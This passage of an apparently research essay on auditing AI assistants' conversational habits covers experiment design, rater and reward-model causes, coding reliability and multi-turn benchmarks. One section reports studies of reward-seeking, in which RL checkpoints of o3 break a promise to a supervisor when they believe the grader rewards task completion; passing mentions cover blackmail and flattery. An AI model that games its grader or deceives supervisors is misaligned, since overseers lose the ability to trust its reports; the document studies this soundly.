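A better experiment would start with a few hundred *prefixes*, conversations cut off just before the assistant's turn. The researcher would choose some that end in a new request, some in "got it" and some in "bye". Each version of the model would then continue the same prefixes: the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model, the preference-optimized model, and the released assistant with and without its system prompt. If offers are already common after pretraining, the reward didn't introduce them. If they appear only with the system prompt, the company's instructions are the likely cause.

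The prefixes can distort the result. If the assistant's earlier turns all end with offers, a model may simply continue the pattern. The researcher should run each prefix again with those offers removed. The pretrained model hasn't learned the chat format, so it also needs a layout that shows whose turn comes next.

The researcher would then write *minimal pairs*, or pairs of responses that differ only in the suspect element. One version of the egg answer would end with the offer of peeling tips, and the other would stop after the cooking times. The difference between the reward model's two scores estimates how much the offer affects the score. Because the offer also makes the answer longer, a third version should end with a neutral sentence of the same length. Testing the offer at several points in a conversation would show whether the reward model accounts for context. If an offer raises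 the score by 0.2 both after a vague request and after "no thanks, bye", the reward model hasn't learned when an offer is appropriate.

DPO has no separate reward model to score the pairs, but the formula for P′(y) can be solved for the difference in reward that the training implied. This difference is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses. In the egg example, a rise from 10% to 45% is a change of 2 in the log-odds, and multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives the original 0.2. The calculation requires access to the probabilities from the model before and after training.

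Three groups of people would rate the same pairs. The first would see only the final response, the second would also see the conversation up to that point, and the last would also see what happened next, such as a user declining the third offer in a row. If the first group prefers the response with the offer and the last group prefers the one without it, the way the developer collected ratings probably encouraged the offers. The table shows what some combinations of results would suggest.

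| When offers become common | What raters choose in minimal pairs | What the reward model scores higher | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any post-training | Either | Either | Pretraining text |
| During supervised fine-tuning | Either | Either | Demonstrations |
| During preference optimization | The offer | The offer | Rater preference |
| During preference optimization | Either, equally often | The offer | Reward-model error |
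| During preference optimization | Either, equally often | Neither | Association with another rewarded feature |
| Only with the system prompt | Either | Either | The company's instructions |

Causes can also combine, so a habit that begins in fine-tuning may still grow during preference optimization. None of these tests can show whether the company chose the pattern deliberately. If it told raters to favour offers, the results would look like ordinary rater preference, and only the rating instructions or someone who worked on the product could distinguish the two.

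The most direct test is to edit the preference data so that offers appear equally often in preferred and rejected responses at each position, then repeat the training with everything else unchanged. If offers no longer increase, their association with preferred responses probably caused the increase. A control run should use data with equally large edits to something irrelevant, and both versions need several runs because results vary by chance.

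A habit that survives this test could still come from reward training. In the example with thorough and brief answers, offers would keep rising because thoroughness still earns reward. Removing a habit from demonstrations is an even less reliable test. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which dropping the examples did not remove date confusion and blackmail, but having a different teacher model write the responses did. So if offers persist after someone deletes them from the fine-tuning data, that data may still be the source.

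Most of these tests are possible only for developers and for researchers who work with open models. Outsiders can vary the instructions to a closed assistant but usually can't inspect its checkpoints, reward model or training data.

### Models that learn to please their graders

The explanations so far treat an offer as a habit that training made more likely. A capable model could also work out what its grader rewards and do it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

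The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

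Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also conformed more closely to the stylistic choices, such as quotation marks, that the grader supposedly rewarded.

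This is good evidence that more reinforcement learning made these checkpoints more sensitive to their beliefs about graders, but it isn't evidence about turn structure. The tasks involved code and honesty, the documents described an automatic code grader rather than people comparing chat responses, and the checkpoints weren't the released assistant. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, though they suggest that a model trained on human feedback might be most aware of rewards in conversation.

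The result may not hold for other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it that didn't find the effect. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so both findings could be right. Its checkpoints could also be used to test whether that reinforcement learning stage causes closing offers.

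A day earlier, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in the forum post *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. Neither covers how assistants open, close or repair a conversation, but researchers could apply the framework to offers or opening compliments by coding them as traits.

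The method of contrasting beliefs could be adapted more directly by giving one copy of an assistant documents in which graders like closing offers and users dislike them, and giving another copy documents in which the preferences are reversed. If the first copy made many more offers than the second, the model would be responding to its beliefs about grading. If neither copy changed its behavior, the offers would look more like an ordinary habit, provided the documents had changed what the models believed.

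### Rewarding what happens later

If the problem is that raters judge a response before its consequences are visible, developers could base the reward on those consequences instead. Instructions alone seem too imprecise. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions where appropriate, the share of turns with one rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the 27.9% for humans. The model's agreement with humans on where to ask them improved but remained low, with a kappa of 0.26.

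*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewarded questions that improved the answer that followed. One model had a task, such as suggesting a recipe, and could question a second model that played a user with particular tastes. GPT-4, which was given those tastes, wrote an ideal answer. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each case, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the first model on the questions in that conversation. After two rounds, an automatic comparison rated its final answers above the original model's on 72% of tasks.

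When the researchers trained the model only on questions, it got worse at answering, so they added examples of answers to the training. The simulated user also always replied and never lost patience, which makes asking questions seem to have fewer drawbacks than it does. *TO-GATE* (2025) takes a related approach, using a version of DPO that compares series of questions. Ordinary DPO relies on a fixed set of preferences and doesn't respond to how a conversation develops.

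*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to counselling. At each turn, the model wrote several possible responses, and a simulation continued the conversation for five steps after each one. An evaluator scored the results, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair for DPO. The researchers report that looking ahead gave the highest and most stable scores. Training without it also helped, raising the average from 3.45 to between 3.57 and 3.78. However, GPT-3.5 simulated the patient and scored the conversations during both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write responses that GPT-3.5 scores highly.

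*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with real people, which compared an assistant trained to ask useful questions with the model it was based on. The trained assistant's output was closer to the intended result, and it asked fewer yes/no questions. It also used about half as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, mainly because it did less hidden reasoning before each reply.

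These studies reward better clarification, and none of them tests closing offers. The choice of which later outcome to reward would be critical for offers. Rewarding longer conversations would favour the "one more thing" that kept people from leaving companion apps. Even rewarding any reply would have reinforced the assistant's question about breakfast after "no thanks, got it", because the user answered. It would be better to reward an offer only when the user accepts it and the result helps with something they wanted, and to penalise it when they have to decline.

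## How reliable the coding is

To report that an assistant asks a new question in 80% of the turns after a sequence closer, someone has to decide which user messages are closers and which assistant sentences are new questions. Other people might decide differently, and some conversation analysts doubt that anyone should turn these decisions into numbers.

### The dispute over coding

Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, discussed the choices behind any count of what people do in talk. An analyst must decide what counts as an occurrence, where one could have occurred, and what kind of talk the data represent. For example, someone counting closing offers must decide whether a hint is an offer, whether to divide by all turns or only those that complete an answer, and whether a customer-service bot can represent a general assistant.

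Stivers (2015), in *Coding social interaction*, accepted that coding can reduce complex behaviour to simplistic categories, but argued that it can still follow the principles of CA if the categories come from close analysis of cases. Conversation analysts already rely on clear descriptions of turn types and on rough counts when they call something common or rare. Formal coding also lets them study whether a practice varies with the speakers' age or language. Kendrick (2017), in *Using Conversation Analysis in the Lab*, made a similar case for experiments.

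In *CA and its heresies*, Macbeth rejects both proposals on ethnomethodological grounds. Ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday activities, shaped CA from the start. Macbeth quotes Schegloff's remark that putting talk into a category is "a taxonomic act, not an analytic one". The category identifies one feature of an event without explaining how the speakers produced it. Macbeth also cites Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, who found that coders relied on what they already knew about the activities they were coding.

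Macbeth's main example is a study of eye blinks in Dutch conversation. The researchers divided listeners' blinks into short and long, with a cut-off at 410 milliseconds, and found that long ones often followed a speaker's self-repair. They took the cut-off from the distribution of their measurements, and Macbeth objects that they never showed the difference mattered to the speakers. An auditor who defined a "long answer" as one over 300 words would have the same problem, unless users responded differently to answers above that length.

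An auditor has to count, because single cases can't show whether training made a habit more common. But Garfinkel's point means that agreement between coders may come from a shared understanding of "got it" rather than from a clear written rule. This is mostly harmless when users share that understanding, but a language model may have learned to treat "got it" differently.

In 2025, *Research on Language and Social Interaction* published a special issue on how to code without losing the context. In *From recordings to codes*, Stivers and Deppermann (2025) ask that codes include a turn's composition and position, and reflect how the participants themselves treat it. In *Finding codability*, Stivers and Rossi (2025) discuss narrowing a phenomenon by its form and place in the sequence before turning it into variables. In *Coding Social Interaction*, Clayman and Heritage (2025) add that coders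 need a policy for incomplete and compound cases.

Turns in assistant logs often perform more than one action. "You're welcome! Are you making breakfast or a salad?" responds to thanks and opens a new topic, so a coder who may choose only one label can't record both actions.

### What kappa corrects for

Suppose two people read 1,000 endings and mark those in which the assistant tries to stop the user from leaving.

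| | Second coder marks it | Second coder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 30 | 20 |
| First coder doesn't | 20 | 930 |

The two coders agreed on 960 endings, or 96%, but 930 of those were endings that neither marked. Of the 70 endings that at least one of them marked, they agreed on only 30.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

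Each coder marked 5% of the endings. If they had chosen endings at random, both would have marked the same 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and left the same 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% unmarked. The expected agreement is therefore 90.5%. The observed agreement was 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

*Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025), an article in the special issue, gives the conventional labels. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

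These labels don't account for how common the feature is. If the same coders had both marked 480 endings, both left 480 unmarked, and each marked 20 that the other didn't, they would again have agreed on 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. The same number of disagreements can therefore produce a kappa of 0.58 for a rare feature and 0.92 for a common one.

The score also depends on the formula. Healey and colleagues describe an alternative, free kappa, which doesn't use the coders' own marking rates. With two categories, it sets the expected agreement at 50%, so the coders in the table would score 0.92 instead of 0.58. Someone could choose free kappa just to make rare codes look reliable. A reader who has the four counts can calculate either score.

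### How far people agree

Repair is the best-tested area, because researchers have written coding schemes for it for more than twenty years. Healey and colleagues collected the published agreement figures, which include these:

| What the coders judged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Repeated words, restarted sentences and fillers | 0.91 |
| Whether a listener raised or furrowed their eyebrows | 0.88 |
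| The form of a clarification request | 0.78 |
| All the main types of repair | 0.76 |
| What a clarification request was asking about | 0.75 |
| The source of the problem behind a clarification request | 0.70 |

Coders tend to agree more about what someone said or did than about what it was meant to achieve. The same words can serve different purposes. "Sorry?" may ask for a repetition or challenge what the other person said, and "Really?" may express surprise without any trouble in understanding. Some studies count "Really?" as repair and others exclude it. In an assistant log, coders will probably agree more about whether a turn ends with a question than about whether the question was useful.

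The 0.76 comes from a protocol that Healey and colleagues use as their main example. Coders answer a series of yes/no questions about each turn, such as whether it changes something said earlier, and the answers determine the turn's category. Selecting and analysing four examples in the usual qualitative way took about twelve hours, while coding them with the protocol took less than one.

The protocol's developers also applied it to 76 examples of repair that conversation analysts had already published. Their categories matched the published analysis in 75% of cases. *Reliability* is whether different coders reach the same answer, and *validity* is whether the answer is right. Coders who follow the same oversimplified rule will make the same mistakes, which count as agreement in kappa.

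With 76 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure runs from about 64% to 83%. Published examples may also be unusually clear or controversial, and analysts sometimes change their minds about them.

One of the German examples shows how an error in coding one turn can also change the category of the next. Two students are planning a flat, and one says "preferably square-shaped, right?" The other says "the mirror", and the first replies, "No, the room." A coder who takes "the mirror" as a check on what should be square will code the repair as started by the listener, while one who takes it as simple confirmation will code it as started by the first speaker, with "No".

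Agreement can fall much further when people judge a whole chat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) each labelled the user's task in WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62% of the labels, with a kappa of only 0.25.

Two annotators labelled the same 254 conversations and disagreed on 97. In 81 of the 97, the same annotator chose "completed" and the other chose a lower label. Many of these conversations involved no real task, just a user writing "Hi" and the assistant asking how it could help. A rule for greetings would probably have prevented much of the disagreement. Without one, any reported failure rate depends heavily on who did the coding.

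The low kappa was useful because it led Hicke and Tomlinson to look at what the code was measuring. They concluded that their automatic labels were mostly picking up whether the user had a concrete task, and sensibly interpreted the completion rates as a proxy for that.

Annotators agree more on narrower questions about chats. In the experiment on unsolvable maths problems, two annotators judged whether 100 answers mentioned the flaw in the question, and reached a kappa of 0.786. Where they disagreed, Lachenmaier and colleagues looked again for an obvious cue and recorded no mention if they found none. This suits a count of warnings that any reader would notice, but it leaves out the subtle ones.

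In *Grounding Gaps*, two of the authors labelled messages as clarification, follow-up, acknowledgement or none of these, with a kappa of 0.72. Shaikh and colleagues report this figure after describing how the two discussed their disagreements and broke ties. If they calculated it after the discussion, it overstates how well two people would agree working alone. The 0.30 to 0.48 given earlier for the same paper is a different measure, of whether people perform these actions at the same points in a conversation.

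Clarification and follow-up questions are easy to confuse, so Shaikh and colleagues describe a simple test from earlier research, in which the coder puts "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K. Are you making breakfast?" sounds natural, so the question is probably a follow-up. "O.K. Do you mean duck eggs?" sounds odd, because the speaker has claimed to understand and then asked what the other person meant, so it is probably a clarification. Coders can apply a test like this more consistently than an abstract definition.

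### How far software agrees with people

To check the judge in NC-Bench, Moore and colleagues had one person label 60 model responses without seeing the judge's labels. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then labeled the same responses. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the exact label and for whether the label counted as a pass.

| Pair | Exact label | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person and Mistral Large, the benchmark's judge | 0.749 | 0.899 |
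| Person and Llama | 0.824 | 0.897 |
| Mistral Large and Llama | 0.806 | 0.863 |

The person and Mistral Large chose different labels for 13 of the 60 responses, but only three of these disagreements changed whether the response passed. Moore and colleagues reasonably treat pass or fail as the more relevant measure for a benchmark score. But the exact label matters more for an audit of endings, because "anything else?" and a change of topic both pass after a sequence closer. A judge could confuse the two every time without lowering the 0.899 agreement on pass or fail.

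The sample is also small. Agreement on 57 of 60 responses is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 86% to 98%, and only eight responses came after a sequence closer. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed on the same labels.

Agreement can also be high overall but low on one category. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and models mark 17 story elements in spoken retellings of picture stories. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.872. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.794 with them, and a small model that can run on a local machine averaged 0.530. But on whether the speaker had mentioned a place, DeepSeek-R1 reached only 0.559, while the small model reached 0.791.

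The four models agreed least with people when coding a character's attempts, with an average agreement of 0.45. They had to distinguish a dog that was grabbing the sausages from one that wanted them or had eaten them. This result comes from stories rather than conversation, but auditors face equally fine distinctions, such as whether an assistant is offering to do something or has started doing it, so they should check agreement for each code separately.

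The models were still useful as a first pass. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 414 stories and people checked every file, which took an estimated 65% less time than coding by hand. But checkers who see the model's label first may tend to accept it, so an auditor should have people code at least part of the data without seeing the labels.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Grounding Gaps*, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.40 for clarification and 0.70 for follow-up questions when the prompt only described the categories. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.91. Two auditors using these different prompts could therefore report very different clarification rates for the same conversations. The 0.85 for clarification is imprecise, because clarification is so rare that the test set probably contained only about twenty cases.

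Shaikh and colleagues developed the prompt on one set of conversations and tested it on another, which guards against tuning the prompt to the test set. Reporting how much the rate varies across several reasonable wordings of the final prompt would also help.

Reliability also depends on details other than the wording. Hicke and Tomlinson cut the middle out of any message longer than 5,000 characters before their judge read it. This would barely affect a count of closing offers, but it could remove a correction from the middle of a long answer.

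Detectors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar data. Healey and colleagues report that the F1 of a program that finds self-repairs in transcripts fell from 85% to 62% on conversations unlike those it had learned from. Another program fell from 80% on human transcripts to 56% on live speech. Both programs are older than today's language models, but until someone has measured the loss, it is safer to assume that a detector will do somewhat worse when moved from phone calls to chat logs, or from last year's assistant to this year's.

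### Correcting a rate for detector error

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other turns that it does not flag. Suppose an assistant makes an unwanted offer in 100 of 1,000 turns, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 85 of the 100 offers and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 turns. An auditor who counts all 130 flags reports a rate of 13%, when the true rate is 10%.

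An auditor who knows both figures can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here this gives (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%.

Without the correction, differences between models look smaller than they are. If a second assistant made unwanted offers in 5% of turns, the same detector would report 9%. The first assistant makes twice as many unwanted offers as the second but would appear to make less than one and a half times as many.

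False alarms are the bigger danger for rare features, as with the Dutch repair detector. The detector in this example would report a 5% rate for an assistant that never made an unwanted offer. Similarly, *Navigating Rifts* reports that models clarified something in 2% of their turns, but that figure means little unless the classifier wrongly flags far fewer than 2% of the other turns.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. If the auditor estimated the specificity of 0.95 by checking 200 ordinary turns, of which the detector wrongly flagged 10, the true specificity could plausibly lie between about 0.91 and 0.97. With an observed rate of 13%, the corrected rate then ranges from about 5% to 12.5%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right.

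Error rates can also differ between the assistants being compared. For example, a detector might find 85% of offers from an older model, which usually writes "Would you like", but only 40% from a newer one, which writes "Just say the word and I'll draft it". If both models make offers in 10% of turns and the detector's specificity is 0.95 for both, it flags 13% of the older model's turns and 8.5% of the newer one's. The newer model then appears to make fewer offers only because it words them differently.

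Lachenmaier and colleagues report only an overall accuracy of 75% for the classifier that looked for warnings in the maths experiment. They trained it on the words in their 100 labelled answers and describe it as a tool for showing general trends. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.75, correcting for its errors would change the warning rate from 69.7% to about 89% for Claude and from 42.2% to about 34% for Phi-4, doubling the gap between them. But many other combinations of sensitivity and specificity could give 75% accuracy, and the classifier may do better with one model's vocabulary than another's, so the true gap is unknown.

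It is safer for the auditor to have people code random samples of flagged and unflagged turns from the log under study than to borrow error rates from other data. In the example with 130 flags, the coders would find real offers in about 65% of the flagged turns and 1.7% of the unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of all turns gives 0.13 × 0.65 + 0.87 × 0.017, or about 10%. The unflagged sample needs to be large because missed offers are rare.

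Hicke and Tomlinson used similar weighting for a different purpose. They drew equal numbers of conversations with each of the judge's three labels, although "completed" was by far the most common label in the full data. On this balanced sample, the judge agreed with one of them 52% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the other 39% (kappa 0.12). After weighting the sample to match the full data, they estimated agreement of 72% with the first annotator and 81% with the second. Agreement with the second became the higher of the two because that annotator and the judge both labelled most conversations "completed". Weighting gives a fair estimate of agreement in the full data, but it doesn't make the judge better at recognising failures.

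### Judges that share the bias

An LLM judge usually goes through post-training of its own. If that training taught it to treat closing offers as part of a good answer, it may fail to flag them in another model's turns. Nobody seems to have tested for this kind of bias in judges that code closing offers, praise or repair.

Adding a second judge won't necessarily reveal the offers the first one missed. If both judges miss the same 40 of 100 offers, they both report 60 and agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Only a comparison with people who coded the same turns independently would reveal the missing 40.

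The NC-Bench check is weak evidence against a strong bias shared by the two judges but not the person. Such a bias should have made the judges agree with each other more often than with the person. On pass or fail, the judges agreed with each other on 56 responses, and each agreed with the person on 57. That difference is negligible, and the check didn't cover closing offers. Bensen's test suggests that models can share a bias, since models from ten families all missed the same reversed decision, but it used only one exchange.

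The risk should be lower when the judge describes a turn than when it evaluates one. A learned taste is less likely to affect its answer to "Does the turn contain a question after the answer is complete?" than to "Is this ending appropriate?" NC-Bench follows this principle by asking the judge for labels and using a fixed rule to reach the verdict. To answer the descriptive question, the judge must still recognise when an answer is complete, and a model that habitually adds more might place that point too late.

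An auditor can test for shared bias by adding closing offers to half of a set of ordinary assistant turns and having the judge code the whole set. If the judge misses the added offers more often than equally obvious features that raters have no reason to like, such as a change of spelling convention, its post-training may be responsible. Using a judge from another company is a weaker safeguard, because different developers may have trained their models on similar preferences.

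Human coders can miss artifacts too. People who use an assistant every day may have stopped noticing how its answers end. Including some coders who rarely use an assistant would help, as would hiding the assistant's name from all the coders.

### Other languages and cultures

A code that works in English may not work in another language, where the same form can have a different function. Healey and colleagues also note that Chinese writing doesn't mark word boundaries, so how a transcriber divides the text can change where a repair could start. To compare languages, some researchers only distinguish repair initiations that locate the problem from those that don't. This distinction is easier to apply, but the scheme that Dingemanse, Kendrick and Enfield published for this purpose has no reported agreement figure.

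Validation often covers fewer languages than the results do. WildChat contains many languages, but Hicke and Tomlinson could skip conversations that weren't in English, so their kappa doesn't measure how well the judge labelled those conversations. The study by Zhao and colleagues covers only Mandarin, so it can't show whether the task was harder in Mandarin than in English.

Error rates may also vary between groups of speakers. Model and human coding agreed less on stories told by young adults, who used more varied vocabulary and often packed several story elements into one utterance. The sample included only three young adults, so this may not hold in general. If it does, an auditor comparing how an assistant treats two groups of users could mistake a difference in detector error for a difference in treatment.

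Culture matters most for codes that depend on what people expect. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that Chinese speakers responded to a different kind of correction than English and German speakers did. Judging whether praise is excessive or a correction is too vague requires coders from the community that uses the assistant. A translated English codebook would still reflect English speakers' expectations.

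### What an audit should report

Healey and colleagues advise researchers to say what question the coding should answer and how much error that question can tolerate. An audit that ranks two assistants needs more precision than one that looks for examples to read closely. Either way, a reader needs at least the following to judge the result:

- The written rule for each code, with borderline cases, and a definition of the turns that make up the denominator.
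- The number of coders, whether they worked independently, and their agreement on each code before any discussion. The full table of counts is better than kappa alone.
- The number of positive cases in the validation sample. A sensitivity of 85% measured on 20 cases could really be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.
- For an automated coder, the model version, the complete prompt, any shortening of the text, and how far the results changed with other wordings.
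- Sensitivity and specificity against human coders, separately for each assistant and each language in the comparison.
- The observed rate and the corrected rate, with a range that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.
- Several full exchanges on which the coders disagreed, with enough of the conversation for a reader to code them again.

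## What turn-by-turn analysis adds to benchmark scores

A turn-by-turn audit takes far more work than running a benchmark, even when the coding is reliable. It is worth doing only if it finds problems that benchmark scores miss.

### What the usual scores leave out

In the simplest benchmarks, a model answers separate prompts, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Nobody replies to the answers, so the score can't show whether a user would have understood them, repeated the question or given up.

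On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into ratings. People can chat for several turns before they vote, but few do. Of 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, the French government's leaderboard, about 89% came after a single user message (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026, *What Wins a Vote?*). Even when someone votes after five messages, the vote doesn't show which turn decided it.

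In other benchmarks, a judge reads a whole conversation and gives it one rating. A 3 out of 5 could describe a dull conversation with no problems, or a good one in which the user spent four turns correcting a misunderstanding. The rating doesn't record where the misunderstanding began or how it grew, even though the judge saw both.

Scoring each turn separately keeps this information, but averaging the scores loses it. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that, when averaging, analysts tend to treat turns as independent, although each one depends on those before it. Suppose an audit covers 50 conversations of 20 assistant turns each, and scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. Under the standard correction for clustered data, those 1,000 turns provide about as much information as 149 independent ones.

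### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose two assistants each have 200 conversations, with five assistant turns in each. Every conversation contains one unclear request and ends with a goodbye. Both assistants ask a question in 20% of their turns.

| What the user has just written | Assistant turns | Questions from A | Questions from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unclear request | 200 | 180 | 10 |
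| A clear request | 600 | 20 | 20 |
| A goodbye | 200 | 0 | 170 |
| All messages | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Assistant A asks a question before answering 90% of unclear requests. Assistant B usually guesses what the user meant, but asks a question after 85% of goodbyes. A developer who saw only that both have an overall question rate of 20% might train both to ask half as many questions, which could help B's users but would probably hurt A's.

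The average also depends on which turns the test includes. A benchmark made up of opening messages contains almost no goodbyes. Without the goodbyes, B would ask questions in 30 of 800 turns, or just under 4%, and would seem to hardly ever ask them.

Real models can differ in a similar way. In the maths experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues, models that gave similar first answers behaved very differently when challenged. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse propose their interactive probes to test how models behave in such exchanges.

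### A benchmark of single replies

*EUDAIMONIA* is a demanding comparison for conversation analysis because it measures flattery, deference and attempts to prolong a conversation without using CA. It tests whether models break any of nine rules for social behaviour drawn from psychological research and advice from practitioners. Of its 969 opening messages, 322 came directly from WildChat users, and language models wrote the other 647 by adapting WildChat messages. An LLM judge checks each reply against the rules that the message might lead a model to break, for a total of 3,147 checks.

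Across 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 13.8% for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3. Models failed 54% of the checks for flattery. The researchers selected messages that had already led at least one model to break a rule, so the 54% isn't the rate in ordinary use. It is also one of the less certain figures, since the judge agreed with human annotators on only 70% of the flattery labels.

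In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6% of the checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on an index of general benchmarks. A capability score therefore can't replace a test of social behaviour. But the paper examined one reply at a time.

The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns. In each, ChatGPT's first reply had broken no rule but a later one had. Each model wrote a new reply to every user message, with ChatGPT's original replies as the earlier turns. Most models failed a larger share of checks than they had on opening messages. Some of that increase comes from the design, because the researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT had broken a rule later, and a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule.

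The ranking changed less than the rates. For the 15 models in both tests, the rank correlation was 0.73, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again came first and second. This suggests that single replies contain much of the information needed to compare models.

Some models' ranks changed a lot, though. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in the longer conversations. GPT-4o rose from tenth to fourth. A company that chose between these two using only opening messages would have picked the one that did worse in longer conversations. GPT-4o's rise depends partly on which checks the researchers included, but even on the checks that came from ChatGPT's original replies, it failed less often than Claude Opus 4.6 (59.0% versus 70.7%).

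In a smaller experiment, a model played the user and continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges. A later reply broke the rule in 82.4% of cases where the first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where the first reply had not. The first reply therefore helps predict later failures, but they are still common after a clean one. Some of the later failures may be due to chance, since slightly rewording an opening message changed the judge's verdict in 21.9% of comparisons.

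### When a request arrives in pieces

The evidence that conversations cause problems for models is stronger for practical tasks. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several. In one task, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the multi-message version, the user might mention the melting last, and a model that has already divided 60 by 20 and answered "three hours" then has to abandon its answer.

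Scores fell by an average of 39% when models received a task's information in pieces over a conversation. Rewording the tasks wasn't the main reason, because models did 95.1% as well as on the original tasks when they received all the pieces together as a list. Laban and colleagues also ran every task ten times. A model's best runs were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but they went wrong much more often.

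The researchers found that models tended to propose complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those answers. In CA terms, they answered where a clarifying question would have fitted. The early answers still lowered scores after the user had supplied all the information. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in conversation and 76.6 if the user restated everything at the end, but 90.9 when it received the same restatement with no conversation before it. A test that gave the model only the final message would not have shown this effect.

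Single-prompt rankings are still useful. The thirteen models that did all six types of task ranked in nearly the same order by their published scores whether the request came in a single prompt or in pieces, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But the order can change within a type of task. When the task was to write commands for other software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.4 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 on single prompts, but they scored 33.3 and 71.0 when the request came in pieces.

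Newer models still have the problem. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team found an average loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the turns that made a model's results worse. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than on the single prompt, replaced one of its earlier replies at a time with "Acknowledged", and had it continue with the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result. Most replacements made no difference, which suggests that particular turns often caused the problem. However, the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and a model can give a different answer on a second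 run, so some of the improvements could be luck. Replacing all the earlier replies in a broader set of 2,973 conversations raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The loss also appears with questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. By the third question, GPT-5's lead had shrunk from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may simply be harder. *TurnWise* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a reply given in conversation with a strong model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models answered using retrieved documents, a stronger model could lose its whole advantage in conversation.

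### Correcting leaderboards for style

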